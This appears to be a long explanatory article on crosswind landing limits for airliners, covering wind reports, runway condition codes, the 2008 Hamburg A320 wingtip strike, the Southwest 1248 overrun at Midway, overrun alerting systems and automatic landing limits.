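The wind is no stronger in the second report, so a crew that listens mainly for the speed could miss the change. Shifts of this size are common in gusty weather. In the ten minutes before the Hamburg wingtip strike, the wind direction ranged from 268° to 323°. ICAO's rules call for a report to include the two extreme directions only when they are at least 60° apart. A standard report could therefore have left out this 55° swing, although the Hamburg controllers had the data.

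Even from the first report, the crew cannot be sure that the landing is within the limit. With gusts of 42 knots, the crosswind component reaches 33 knots when the wind comes from 322°. A station that rounds to the nearest 10° reports any direction between 315° and 325° as "320°", so the crosswind in gusts could be anywhere from 30 to 34 knots.

Two other reporting rules could mislead this crew. If the tower reported 340° at 30 knots with no gust, the calculated crosswind would be 28 knots, but unreported gusts could reach 39 knots, giving a crosswind of 37. And if the 320° came from a METAR, which gives direction from true north, at an airport where magnetic north lies 15° west of true north, the magnetic direction would be 335° and the crosswind in gusts would be 38 knots rather than 32. A calculated margin of one knot is therefore too small to rely on.

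### The wind on the navigation display

Airliners also show a wind on the navigation display, calculated by the flight management system (FMS), the computer that handles navigation and performance. This wind is a poor guide near touchdown, although it can seem more trustworthy than a tower report because it updates continuously and describes the air around the aircraft itself.

The FMS compares the aircraft's motion over the ground with its motion through the air and attributes the difference to wind. It assumes that the aircraft moves through the air in the direction its nose points. When the aircraft is following the runway centreline, the calculation amounts to this:

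**displayed crosswind = airspeed × sin(angle between the nose and the centreline)**

The formula works well in a steady crabbed approach. At 140 knots, a crab angle of 9° gives a crosswind of 22 knots. But the result is very sensitive to errors in heading or track, since an error of one degree changes it by about 2.4 knots.

The assumption behind the formula is false in a sideslip. Once the pilot has decrabbed, the nose points along the centreline, the angle is zero, and the formula gives a crosswind of zero, although the aircraft is still in a 22-knot crosswind. Van Es quotes a chief test pilot at McDonnell Douglas as saying that a pilot could get any crosswind he liked from the FMS by sideslipping. If a pilot uses the wing-low method from far out, the FMS will show too little crosswind for most of the approach.

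The FMS also filters and delays its result. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, it averages the wind over 30 seconds. In that time, an aircraft on a normal approach at 140 knots covers more than two kilometres and descends about 370 feet. When the aircraft passes 200 feet, the average still includes wind measured at 570 feet, where it is much stronger than at the runway. The system does not correct the figure to a height of 10 metres.

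Height and averaging usually make the FMS crosswind look too strong, while a sideslip makes it look too weak, so a crew cannot apply a standard correction. It is also the wrong figure to compare with most limits. The BEA's *Approach with strong turbulent lateral wind, destabilization below 200 ft, late flare* (2017), the investigation report on an Airbus A319 that landed hard in a strong, turbulent crosswind at Paris Charles de Gaulle in December 2011, specifies that the aircraft's 38-knot demonstrated value includes gusts and refers to the wind at the ground. Higher up, the FMS wind is still useful, because a large difference from the tower's report warns the crew that the wind will change during the descent.

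### How runway condition changes the limit

Since November 2021, ICAO has called on airports worldwide to describe runway surfaces in a single format, the global reporting format. An inspector examines each third of the runway and records what is on it, how deep that layer is, and how much of the surface it covers. A matrix converts these observations into a runway condition code from 6 to 0.

| Code | Typical surface | Expected braking |
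|---|---|---|
| 6 | Dry | Normal |
| 5 | Wet, or up to 3 mm of slush or snow; frost | Good |
| 4 | Compacted snow at −15°C or colder | Good to medium |
| 3 | Slippery when wet; more than 3 mm of snow; warmer compacted snow | Medium |
| 2 | More than 3 mm of standing water or slush | Medium to poor |
| 1 | Ice | Poor |
| 0 | Wet ice, or water on top of compacted snow | Less than poor |

The inspector can lower a code if the inspection vehicle slides or if pilots report worse braking than the matrix predicts. The crew receives three codes, one for each third of the runway, along with the type and depth of the contamination. For example, "5, 5, 2" could mean a wet runway with standing water at one end.

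Many airlines then list a crosswind limit for each code or braking category. Suppose, for illustration, that the airline in the example above allowed 33 knots at code 5 and 25 knots at code 3. With the wind at 320°, the 32-knot crosswind in gusts would be just within the limit on a wet runway but 7 knots above it on a snow-covered one. The code describes braking, so the airline has to assume that sideways grip falls along with it. As van Es pointed out, that part of the limit depends on simulator models that nobody has checked with crosswind flight tests on slippery runways.

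Runway reports also go out of date, usually more slowly than wind reports but with less warning. An inspector needs a gap in the traffic to drive along the runway, and the codes describe the surface at that time. A heavy shower can leave more than 3 mm of water on a poorly drained section, which takes it from code 5 to code 2. Airports are supposed to issue a new report after a significant change, but someone has to notice the change first. A SNOWTAM, the notice that distributes these reports to airlines and crews, can remain valid for up to eight hours. The codes also leave out small patches, because a third of the runway still gets code 6 if no more than a quarter of it is wet or contaminated.

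*Crosswind Landings*, an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, says crews may find it difficult to apply crosswind limits for runways that are not dry, given what they know about the wind and the surface at the time. It also cites a recommendation that authorities evaluate airlines' limits against measured friction and consider approving those limits separately. An Airbus briefing note, also on SKYbrary, advises the pilot flying to question the runway the controller has assigned if its condition and the crosswind do not allow a safe landing.

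### Hamburg, 1 March 2008

At Hamburg, the crew had an up-to-date report of wind above the figure in their manuals. They continued because they did not regard the gust value as a limit.

The A320 left Munich at 12:31 local time, about two hours late, as the storm Emma crossed Germany. The crew planned for Runway 23 using the ATIS wind, which gave a 28-knot crosswind in gusts, but the weather soon became much worse. The Aviationist's *Lufthansa A320 wingstrike at Hamburg* (2008) gives the METAR for 13:20, about half an hour before the aircraft finally landed, as 290° at 28 knots gusting to 48. That is a 42-knot crosswind in gusts on Runway 23.

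The tower's reports showed the same change. According to FlightGlobal's coverage of the BFU's preliminary findings, the controller reported the wind as 28 knots gusting to 47 when the aircraft was established on the approach. Reuss writes that the last report before touchdown was 300° at 33 knots, again gusting to 47. So the crew had heard the 47-knot figure more than once and had time to compare it with the manual's "33 kt gusting up to 38 kt".

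Under the operations manual, the steady crosswind and gust component "must not exceed the values specified". Where no gust limit was specified, the crew should consider gusts whenever they were operationally significant. Read literally, the first rule applied, because the A320's figure included a gust value. But the manuals listed that figure as a maximum demonstrated crosswind without defining the term. The crew did not interpret the instruction as a limit or consider the gusts limiting.

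FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft's quick-reference handbook gave another limit, 30 knots for a manually flown crosswind landing. The steady crosswind in the last report was about 31 knots, so by this figure the landing was marginal even without the gusts.

The crew's reading was common. In the BFU's survey, pilots were about evenly divided on whether the maximum demonstrated crosswind was a guide or a limit. The BFU also asked them whether the aircraft could land in a situation very close to the one at Hamburg, with the same demonstrated value and a gust component of 40 knots. Their answers again differed significantly.

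The copilot disconnected the autopilot at 940 feet, and the approach remained stable until about eight seconds before touchdown. The aircraft touched down in a 4° left bank and bounced. The captain took control after the second contact, and neither pilot realised that the wing had hit the ground.

There was no significant gust while the copilot was decrabbing, so the gusts above the demonstrated value did not directly tip the wing. The BFU blamed a combination of factors and called her sidestick inputs logical, but still concluded that a go-around would have been reasonable given the reported wind. That conclusion is sound, because a margin is meant to cover problems the crew does not know about, such as the reduced roll control after the first touchdown on this flight.

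The case summary *A320, Hamburg Germany, 2008* quotes findings that the copilot had never landed an A320 in such a strong crosswind, that the simulator training had not included an exercise that reproduced real conditions, and that at times she was close to the limit of her mental reserves. The BFU thought it would have been appropriate to treat the landing as a "critical landing", which the company's manual required the captain to fly himself. It found the wind that day significant but not unusual, and close to the forecast, so the crew could have decided well before the approach who would fly.

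The BFU made twelve recommendations, five of them in March 2009, a year before the final report. It asked Airbus to correct its contradictory landing instructions and change the flight-control logic, and asked Lufthansa to align its own instructions with the manufacturer's. Together, two of the recommendations would give crews one binding crosswind limit. Airbus was to move the demonstrated crosswind value out of the limitations chapter and label it as information, and the German aviation authority was to make sure that airlines set their own maximum values.

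The BFU also proposed that airlines have a unit to support crews in extreme weather. The unit could cancel flights but would not reduce the commander's authority. The BFU asked EASA to commission research into how airports could detect gusts near the ground and how pilots should receive the data.

### What NLR found about pilots and wind sources

EASA responded with a study of available gust-detection technology and how crews interpret gust data. Van Es and his colleague Emmanuel Isambert carried it out at NLR. They sent a questionnaire to 115 operators in Asia, Europe and North America and received 36 replies. The percentages below all come from Rosenkrans's account. They may not represent the industry, because operators interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply.

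Among the respondents, 82.9% treated their crosswind values as hard limits, but they calculated the wind in different ways. A third did not include gusts. Two-thirds had a procedure for calculating the crosswind component, and 58% of those specified how to count gusts, or about four in ten of all respondents. A few left the question to the captain. Two airlines with the same aircraft, limit and wind report could therefore reach opposite decisions.

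Operators also disagreed about the FMS wind. Some encouraged pilots to use it and considered this good airmanship. Others strictly prohibited it because they had nearly lost aircraft when crews relied on it. The limitations of the calculation support the prohibition, at least for the last part of the approach.

All the respondents named the tower's wind report as their primary source. But in the reports of actual occurrences that the researchers read, the crew had usually considered only the ATIS wind it had used to prepare the approach. In the half hour or so between preparation and landing, the wind had changed, often for the worse. Van Es and Isambert recommended that crews always base the decision on the latest wind report.

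Some crews ask the controller for instantaneous winds, the sensor readings before averaging. NLR advises against this. Van Es described several incidents in which the pilot asked for a new reading every ten seconds until one was below the company limit, then landed and ran off the runway. A pilot who stops at the first acceptable reading is selecting a lull. If each reading had a one-in-four chance of being below the limit, independently of the others, a pilot who asked for six in a minute would get at least one acceptable reading 82% of the time. Real readings ten seconds apart are not independent, but a pilot who keeps asking will still tend to get an unusually low one.

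NLR recommended handling gusts with a method that the United States made mandatory in the 1950s and 1960s. The crew calculates the crosswind component of the steady wind as usual, then adds the gust as if it blew straight across the runway, since a gust can come from a different direction than the average wind. In the example with the wind at 320°, the steady crosswind is 23 knots and the gust adds 12. The total of 35 knots exceeds the 33-knot limit even before the wind shifts.

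The method would also rule out some landings that turn out well, such as the Hamburg crew's later landing on Runway 33. The last wind report before it was 290° at 27 knots gusting to 49. The ordinary calculation gives a crosswind of about 31 knots in gusts, but NLR's gives about 39, just above the demonstrated value of 38. EASA's later bulletin did not adopt the method and left operators to decide whether to count gusts. Better wind data and a stricter calculation can prevent only some of the accidents, because more than half of the occurrences NLR compared took place in crosswinds below the demonstrated value. In many of the cases NLR selected, the pilot had used the wrong landing technique.

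## How landing calculators and runway alerts produce advice

Flight-deck computers use wind and runway reports to estimate where the aircraft will stop. A landing calculator makes this estimate before the approach, from figures the pilot enters. A runway-overrun alerting system repeats it continuously during the last half-minute of flight and the landing roll. The systems in this section follow fixed rules, and both kinds check whether the runway is long enough. Crosswind has little effect on either estimate, so an aircraft can have plenty of room to stop even when the crosswind is far above the aircraft's limit.

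### How a calculator arrives at a stopping margin

According to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun and Collision, Southwest Airlines Flight 1248* (2007), many airlines at that time still gave their crews printed tables of landing distances. A pilot using a table has to find the right row and column, interpolate between values and apply corrections. A calculator does this automatically, which saves work at a busy time. But a printed table normally lists its assumptions next to the figures, while a calculator may not show them.

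Southwest's calculator is unusually well documented because of an accident in 2005. It ran on a laptop behind the captain's seat. Pilots entered the runway, the wind speed and direction, the expected weight at touchdown, the temperature, the altimeter setting and the braking action, which is a rating of good, fair, poor or nil that other pilots give based on how well their aircraft slowed down.

The landing distance has two parts. The air distance runs from the start of the usable runway to the touchdown point, which Southwest's program put at 1,500 feet. The ground roll follows, and in simplified form it is:

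**ground roll = (ground speed at touchdown)² ÷ (2 × average deceleration)**

The ground roll increases with the square of the ground speed, so even a modest tailwind adds a lot of distance. An aircraft that touches down at an airspeed of 140 knots with a 10-knot tailwind has a ground speed of 150 knots, and its ground roll is about 15% longer than in still air. The deceleration is harder to predict. Manufacturers measure stopping distances on dry runways in flight tests, but they usually calculate them for other surfaces.

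Southwest's program calculated the distance for the minimum, medium and maximum settings of the automatic brakes. For each setting it displayed a stopping margin, the length of runway left after the aircraft had stopped. Positive margins appeared in black on white and negative ones in white on red.

A landing distance calculated without an added margin doesn't allow for a late touchdown or a runway more slippery than reported. Before departure, US rules require airlines to multiply the landing distance from flight tests by 1.67 for a dry runway and by 1.92 for a wet or slippery one. In 2005 the rules didn't require a calculation on arrival, so they required no arrival margin. Southwest required its crews to calculate the distance before every landing, which was more than many airlines did. But it allowed them to land with any positive margin.

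The program also displayed the tailwind and crosswind components. If the wind exceeded the airline's limits for the selected braking action, the program listed those limits at the bottom of the screen. It therefore seems to have checked the crosswind as well as displaying it, although the NTSB shows the warning only for a tailwind. This check was separate from the stopping margin. Airlines program their calculators differently, so crews need to know whether theirs checks the crosswind, only displays it or leaves it out.

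### Southwest 1248 at Chicago Midway

On 8 December 2005, Southwest flight 1248, a Boeing 737-700 with 103 people on board, flew from Baltimore to Chicago Midway in heavy snow. While the crew held for ploughs to clear the runway, the first officer entered the latest data. The wind was 090° at 11 knots, which gave an 8-knot tailwind and a 7-knot crosswind on Runway 31C.

Pilots who had already landed reported good or fair braking on the first half of the runway and poor braking on the second. The program did not accept mixed reports, so the first officer ran it once for fair and once for poor. With the automatic brakes at maximum, it calculated that the airplane would stop with about 560 feet of runway left in fair braking and about 40 feet in poor. Either margin was acceptable under Southwest's policy, although neither pilot was comfortable with the smaller one.

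The program calculated the 40-foot margin using a 5-knot tailwind, although the screen showed 8 knots. Southwest's tailwind limit was 10 knots, or 5 knots when braking was poor, and if the tailwind exceeded the limit, the program used the limit in its distance calculation. With the actual 8 knots, the margin would have been minus 260 feet, displayed in white on red.

The screen did show the 8-knot tailwind in white on red, and below it the limits of 5 knots for tailwind and 10 for crosswind. But nothing indicated that the program had calculated the margin with 5 knots. One odd result hinted at it. At the minimum brake setting, the margin was minus 810 feet for fair braking and minus 730 for poor, as if the aircraft needed less room on the more slippery surface. The lower tailwind in the second calculation would explain this. (One passage in the NTSB report applies the 5-knot cap to the fair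 result too, but that does not fit the 10-knot limit for fair braking.)

The crew also misunderstood how the program treated reverse thrust. Its calculations included reverse thrust for the 737-700 but not for the airline's 737-300s and 737-500s, which the same pilots flew. The crew believed that the program left it out for all three models, so they expected reverse thrust to give them several hundred feet more than the screen showed. The airline's manual contributed to the misunderstanding. Until a week before the accident, two of its three passages on the subject were wrong, and one was still wrong on the day of the accident.

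Finally, Southwest had programmed the calculator with more optimistic performance data than Boeing recommended for braking rated worse than "good." The table compares the margins at the maximum brake setting.

| Calculation | Fair braking | Poor braking |
|---|---|---|
| As displayed to the crew | 560 ft | 40 ft |
| Southwest's data with the actual 8-knot tailwind | 560 ft | −260 ft |
| Boeing's data with the actual 8-knot tailwind | −260 ft | −2,070 ft |

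The crew could have decided without these figures. Southwest's manual told pilots to use the worst term in a mixed braking report, which here was "poor". That meant the 5-knot tailwind limit applied and the crew should have diverted. The captain knew that limit and said he was glad it would keep them from landing if the braking was poor. But neither pilot knew the rule about mixed reports, which Southwest did not routinely cover in training. They agreed to divert only if the tailwind rose above 10 knots or if pilots reported poor braking along the whole runway. Other Southwest crews had just landed in similar conditions, and the NTSB thought this had probably influenced them.

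The aircraft touched down about 1,250 feet along the runway, earlier than the program assumed. The captain had trouble moving the reverse-thrust levers, and then the automatic brakes, which neither pilot had used before, distracted him. The first officer began deploying the reversers about 15 seconds after touchdown. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at about 50 knots, broke through the airport fence and hit a car on the road outside, killing a child in the car.

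The NTSB gave the late use of reverse thrust as the probable cause. Its simulations support that finding, since maximum reverse from two seconds after touchdown until the aircraft stopped would have left 271 feet of runway. The calculator's advice was also poor. It had shown a positive margin even for poor braking, but in another simulation, a crew following the normal procedure Southwest taught, which reduces reverse thrust from 80 knots, would have needed about 1,351 feet beyond the end of the runway.

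Much of the difference came from the surface, where the aircraft's braking ability was about five times worse than on a bare, dry runway. Half an hour earlier, the airport's friction-measuring vehicle had produced a reading that a witness at the public hearing associated with bare and dry conditions. A calculator cannot correct for an input this far off, so its result needs a safety margin.

### What the NTSB recommended

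The NTSB urged the FAA to require a landing-distance calculation before every landing, with a margin of at least 15%. It also wanted onboard calculators to display their critical assumptions automatically and clearly, and airlines to train pilots and dispatchers in those assumptions and in reading braking reports. It called for a minimum standard for relating runway reports to an aircraft's braking, and for the pilot monitoring to check that the reversers had deployed. Most of these recommendations went to the FAA in a letter, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), which noted that such calculators were then subject only to advisory guidance, with no design or certification requirements.

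The FAA acknowledged at the hearing that no specific study supported the 15% figure. A 15% margin would still have changed the decision at Midway. The screen listed 5,826 feet of runway, so the 560-foot margin for fair braking implied a landing distance of 5,266 feet. Adding 15% gives about 6,056 feet, which exceeds the runway length by 230 feet, even with Southwest's optimistic data.

After the accident, Southwest added the 15% margin and changed the display to show how much reverse thrust each result assumed. It also hid the stopping margin whenever the tailwind was above the limit. This was probably the most useful change to the display, because a crew doesn't need a stopping margin for a wind in which it isn't allowed to land.

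A landing calculation helps only if the crew does it. In 2007 a Pinnacle Airlines regional jet ran off the end of a snow-covered runway at Traverse City, Michigan. The airline required a calculation with a 15% margin, but the pilots had not done it. The NTSB found that the calculation would have forced them to divert.

### Overrun alerts in the air and on the ground

A landing calculator's result gets older as the aircraft descends, and it depends on the pilot landing as planned. A runway overrun awareness and alerting system (ROAAS) instead assesses the landing as it develops. Airbus calls its version the Runway Overrun Prevention System (ROPS). According to *Runway Overrun Prevention System (ROPS)*, a product page from the Airbus subsidiary Navblue, ROPS automatically detects which runway the aircraft is approaching, even after a late runway change.

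The UK Civil Aviation Authority's certification text *CS 26 205 Runway overrun awareness and alerting systems* describes a system that predicts in real time where the aircraft will stop. The predictions start at a given height above the runway and use energy-based calculations. The system compares the stopping point with the end of the runway and alerts the crew to any risk of an overrun, both in flight and on the ground. A manufacturer may also add automatic braking.

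ROPS gives alerts in the air from 400 feet, about half a minute before touchdown on a normal approach. According to Airbus' *The Runway Overrun Prevention System* (2009), the alert in the air is meant to prompt a go-around, and the alert on the ground is meant to prompt a stop. On the ground, the crew should apply and hold maximum braking and maximum reverse thrust, according to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026).

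In the air, the system can account for a rising tailwind or a long landing, but it has to use an assumed braking performance. It can use the actual deceleration only after touchdown, so an alert about a slippery runway may come only then, when a go-around is much harder or no longer possible.

A live system's advantage over a calculator is clearest when the reports are wrong. Airbus' *Using aircraft as sensors to prevent runway overrun* (2024) describes an overrun with three causes: inaccurate wind information, a snow-covered runway that was slipperier than expected, and too little use of brakes and reversers. Entering those reports into a calculator would have carried the first two errors into the result. A live system takes the wind's effect from the aircraft's own speed and can detect weak braking during the landing roll. At Midway, where the reversers stayed stowed for 15 seconds, an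 alert calling for maximum reverse would have drawn the crew's attention to them.

### Evidence from service

Most of the published evidence that these alerts work comes from Airbus, which sells ROPS. Its *ROPS et Al* (2014), a presentation to an ICAO seminar, claims "3 overruns already prevented". Its *Introduction to ROPS* (2015) describes two events without identifying the airlines. In one, the tailwind increased during the approach until the predicted stopping distance was longer than the runway, and the alert sounded 10 feet above the ground. In the other, the crew accidentally selected forward idle thrust during the landing roll, the deceleration dropped, and the system alerted them.

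Airbus (2016) also reports that an A380 crew went around after an alert caused by increasing tailwinds, and that another crew stopped safely on an icy runway after an alert to use maximum braking and reverse. The A380 event may be the same as the tailwind event from 2015, so adding up these accounts could count one event twice. The accounts show that the system can detect the problems it was built for, but not how often it raises false alerts or how often crews ignore it. No independent body appears to have published figures on either.

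Airbus's description of ROPS as "a key contributor" to the fall in landing overruns over the last 20 years is hard to accept as stated. The system may well have prevented some overruns, but it cannot explain most of a decline that began before it existed and includes many aircraft without it. ROPS was first certified in 2009, for the A380, and reached the much more numerous A320 family only in 2013. By Airbus's count in early 2026, 35% of the A320 family and 22% of A330s had it.

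### Which aircraft must carry overrun alerting

The equipment rules apply to newly built aircraft. The UK CAA's *26.205 Runway overrun awareness and alerting systems* covers large aeroplanes in commercial air transport that received their first individual certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2026. An exemption then postponed the requirement to 30 June 2026, according to the UK CAA's *Delayed applicability of Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROASS) requirement 26.205(a)* (2025). FlightGlobal reported that the EU deadline was set to move from 1 January 2025 to 1 July 2026 because manufacturers were struggling to develop and certify the equipment.

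Both dates have passed, so unless regulators have granted further delays, new large airliners entering commercial service in the UK or the EU must now have an overrun alerting system. Older aircraft don't need one, so some crews will fly without it for many years.

Some manufacturers barely met the deadline or missed it. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) reported the European approval in July 2026, after Brazil's regulator had certified the system. Thierry Dubois's *Airbus Develops A220 Runway Overrun Prevention System* gives 2027 as the planned introduction for the Airbus A220. New A220s would presumably need an exemption until then.

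AIN says the Embraer system uses "predictive algorithms", but these need not be machine learning. Any system that meets the rule has to predict a stopping point, and ordinary equations can do that. Machine learning may come to this field later. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names overrun alerting as a possible first use.

### Approach-stability and windshear alerts

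An approach is stable if the aircraft is on the correct path, at the right speed and ready for landing by a set height, often 1,000 or 500 feet. Airbus's *Further Preventing Runway Overrun* lists unstable approaches among the most common factors contributing to landing accidents and incidents. Some aircraft have alerts for an approach that is too fast or too steep, or for flaps that are not in the landing position. These alerts do not compare the crosswind with a limit. Gusts may trigger one by disturbing the speed or descent, but a skilled pilot can fly a stable approach in a crosswind too strong for landing. The Hamburg approach, for example, was stable until the last few seconds.

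Windshear is a sudden change in wind speed or direction over a short distance. Reactive windshear systems detect it from the aircraft's motion once the aircraft has flown into it, while predictive systems use the weather radar to detect it ahead. Both mainly detect changes that would make the aircraft lose speed or height. A strong but steady crosswind does not cause either loss, so it can exceed the crosswind limit without triggering an alert.

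### Why enough runway to stop does not mean enough control

The table shows what each aid compares and how it treats the crosswind.

| Aid | What it compares | Crosswind |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest's calculator in 2005 | Landing distance with runway length | Displayed and apparently checked, separately from the stopping margin |
| Overrun alerting | Predicted stopping point with the end of the runway | Not compared with a limit |
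| Approach-stability alerts | Speed, path and configuration with set values | Not compared with a limit |
| Windshear alerts | Changes in the wind with a threshold | Not compared with a limit |

The UK rule requires alerts only for "longitudinal" excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the end of the runway. The aircraft at Leeds had enough runway to stop but went off the side, which these alerts are not meant to prevent.

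A strong crosswind can make the stopping estimate look slightly better. An aircraft that crabs into a direct 35-knot crosswind at an airspeed of 140 knots has a ground speed of about 136 knots. By the simplified formula above, its ground roll is about 6% shorter than in still air, although extra approach speed for gusts can cancel this out. Most crosswinds also have a headwind or tailwind component. At Leeds, the steady wind included about 8 knots of headwind, which shortened the distance the aircraft needed to stop, while the crosswind made it harder to keep straight.

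Stopping and steering also compete for the same grip. A tyre can produce only a limited total force against the runway, and in a simplified model:

**(braking force)² + (sideways force)² cannot exceed (available grip)²**

If braking uses 80% of a tyre's grip, about 60% remains for holding the aircraft against the wind, and if braking uses 95%, only about 31% remains. Snow or water reduces the total grip, so a crew that needs hard braking to stop in time has little sideways grip left. Reverse thrust helps the aircraft stop but can make the rudder less effective, as it did at Little Rock. An overrun alert on the ground calls for maximum braking and maximum reverse, but in a strong crosswind these inputs may make it hard to stay on the runway.

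On a dry 3,000-metre runway, a landing calculator could show a comfortable stopping margin even with a crosswind 10 knots above the operator's limit. The crew would still have to choose another runway or divert.

### When no alert sounds

Crews may also mistakenly take silence as a sign that the landing is safe. Many aircraft do not have an alerting system installed. Installed systems give no stopping-distance alerts until the aircraft descends to their activation height, which is 400 feet for ROPS. Even below that height, silence means only that the latest estimated stopping distance fits within the runway. In the tailwind event that Airbus described, the system gave no alert until the aircraft was at 10 feet, a second or two before touchdown.

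The estimate can also be wrong without triggering an alert, for example if the runway is more slippery than the system assumed before touchdown. Navblue calls ROPS a "safety net", and crews should use it as one. They should decide whether to land using the calculation, the latest reports and the limits, then treat an alert as a reason to abandon the landing. The absence of an alert is not evidence about the crosswind, since a crosswind of 40 knots would no more trigger one than a crosswind of 10.

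## Automatic landing and its wind limits

The crosswind approved for automatic landing is often lower than the value test pilots demonstrated when landing by hand, according to van Es, although the autopilot can land an airliner in fog too thick for the pilots to see the runway. The approved value is a limit whenever the crew uses automatic landing.

### From the radio beams to the runway

Conventional autoland follows the two radio beams of the instrument landing system. The localiser marks the extended centreline of the runway, and the glideslope marks the descent path, usually at about 3°. The crew arms the approach mode, and the autopilot captures each beam when the aircraft reaches it. The autopilot then measures how far the aircraft is from each beam and steers back towards it, while the autothrottle holds the speed.

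In a crosswind, the autopilot turns into the wind until the aircraft stops drifting off the localiser, which produces the right crab angle without needing a wind report. The crew therefore has to compare the reported wind with the autoland limit.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* contains the US criteria for these systems. From 300 feet to touchdown, the aircraft must stay within about a sixth of the localiser needle's full deflection 95% of the time. The airspeed must stay within 5 knots of the approach speed, except in momentary gusts.

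Close to the ground, the autopilot stops following the glideslope and uses a radio altimeter, which measures height with reflected radio waves. The autopilot raises the nose to slow the descent (the flare) while the autothrottle reduces the engines to idle. Many systems also align the aircraft with the runway before touchdown. The FAA wants this alignment to resemble a pilot's technique, typically the wing-low sideslip.

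After touchdown, a system with a rollout function lowers the nose and follows the localiser down the centreline until the aircraft slows to a safe taxi speed. The rudder is less effective at low speed, and the FAA may consider this when deciding what level of approval to grant.

### What the crew monitors

During an autoland, the pilots check that each mode engages at the expected height. They also watch the speed and the deviation from both beams, and look out for warnings. They should take over if the flare or alignment does not begin, if the aircraft leaves the beams or the centreline, or if a new wind report exceeds the limit.

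After a fault, a fail-passive system disconnects and leaves the aircraft in trim, without a significant change of path, and the pilot must then land by hand or go around. A fail-operational system can still align the aircraft, flare and touch down safely after any single fault. With either system, the pilot flying must be able to disconnect the autopilot at any time and land or go around.

A late takeover is difficult in a crosswind because, at a normal descent rate, a pilot who disconnects the autopilot at 100 feet has about eight seconds to get a feel for the controls, decrab and flare. If the wind is above the autoland limit but within the manual one, and the crew can see the runway, it is better to disconnect early and land by hand. In dense fog, the crew has to find another runway or divert.

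### Why the autoland value is always a limit

The manual value rests on a test pilot's judgement and is usually only information, whereas van Es writes that the autoland value is always a limit. The difference probably reflects the evidence behind each value. A manufacturer seeking autoland approval has to show that bad landings are extremely rare within a defined range of conditions, and its evidence does not cover conditions outside that range.

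The FAA's main criteria for a system without faults are below. The distances from the centreline are for a runway 150 feet wide, so a tyre 70 feet out is 5 feet from the edge.

| Outcome | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 200 ft beyond the start of the runway | 1 in 1 million |
| Touchdown more than 2,700 ft beyond it | 1 in 1 million |
| Outer landing gear more than 70 ft from the centreline at touchdown | 1 in 1 million |
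| Outer tyre more than 70 ft from the centreline during the rollout | 1 in 1 million |
| Bank angle at which a wing or engine touches the ground | 1 in 10 million |

No flight-test programme could confirm such figures directly. If a system completes a number of landings without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

**highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of landings**

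A hundred perfect landings show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is probably below one in a million, test pilots would have to make about three million landings without a failure.

Manufacturers instead model the aircraft, its autopilot and the radio beams on a computer, then simulate a large number of landings with different weights, speeds, runway slopes, winds and turbulence. They must also fly a smaller number of real landings to show that the touchdowns fall within the area the simulation predicted.

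The FAA accepts simulation for automatic landings, but not as proof of a higher demonstrated crosswind for manual ones. This makes sense partly because engineers can run the autopilot's own control rules in a simulation but cannot reproduce how an airline pilot would fly at the end of a night flight. The FAA specifies a validated ground model for simulator tests of rollout faults, where tyre grip matters.

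These probabilities are averages over the winds an aircraft is expected to meet, most of which are light. Suppose 1% of landings took place in crosswinds close to the limit and accounted for all the failures. An average risk of one in a million would then mean a risk of one in 10,000 on those landings. A crew landing just inside the limit may therefore face a much higher risk than the average.

The approved wind limit can also depend on the aircraft's condition. The FAA asks manufacturers to demonstrate automatic landings with one engine failed in a crosswind of at least 10 knots from each side. A crew that loses an engine therefore needs to check whether a lower limit applies.

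### Automatic landings above the limit

Van Es gives two examples of aircraft that landed automatically in crosswinds much stronger than their approved limits. The Boeing 767-400 has an autoland crosswind limit of 25 knots, but flight tests showed that it could land in 40 knots. The Fokker 100 has the same limit and landed in up to 38 knots, including gusts.

He attributes the low limits mainly to cost. Approval takes a lot of time, and airlines need autoland mostly in fog, when a high crosswind limit is of little use. He thinks many systems could handle stronger crosswinds. He adds that the limit sometimes reflects a constraint in the system itself, and a crew that sees "25 knots" in its manual can't tell which explanation applies.

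The test flights are also too few to show that autoland is safe above its approved limit. If an autoland system failed once in every hundred landings at 40 knots, it would still complete ten in a row about 90% of the time. That failure rate would be unacceptable in airline service, but a short test programme would probably miss it. The tests are a good reason for a manufacturer to run more simulations and apply for a higher limit. Until the regulator approves one, the crew must comply with the existing limit.

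As with manual limits, the crew needs to know whether gusts count toward the autoland limit. At Leeds, the steady crosswind of 22 knots would have been within a 25-knot autoland limit, but the crosswind of 35 knots in gusts would have exceeded it.

### Garmin Emergency Autoland

Garmin's Emergency Autoland is designed to land light aircraft and business jets when the pilot can no longer fly. It uses satellite-based approaches, so the airport does not need an instrument landing system. It chooses the airport by rules that Garmin's engineers wrote, and the news service The Air Current describes the system as deterministic, meaning that it follows fixed rules rather than using machine learning. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft had the system by October 2026 and that it had recently become available on twin-engine jets for the first time.

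A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with a button. It can also start automatically if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or the cabin loses pressure. After a pressure loss, the aircraft first makes an emergency descent to 15,000 feet, and Autoland then starts if the pilots do not intervene, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*.

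The system then chooses an airport. In *Emergency Autoland*, an article for EASA, Franklin (2021) says it considers suitable airports within 200 nautical miles, along with runway length and width, distance, fuel, terrain and weather. *Hands off*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, adds the crosswind component. Each criterion has a weight, and the aircraft manufacturer sets some of the criteria. For the M600, Piper set an ideal minimum runway length of 5,000 feet but accepted 4,500 if there was no alternative, according to Twin & Turbine (2019). Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot* reports that the calculation takes about three-tenths of a second.

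The system gets its weather data from satellite and ground broadcasts and does not use the aircraft's own radar when choosing where to land. The wind data presumably comes from METARs, which are usually older than a tower report. The system cannot act on what controllers say, so only a person listening to the radio could use a last-minute wind report.

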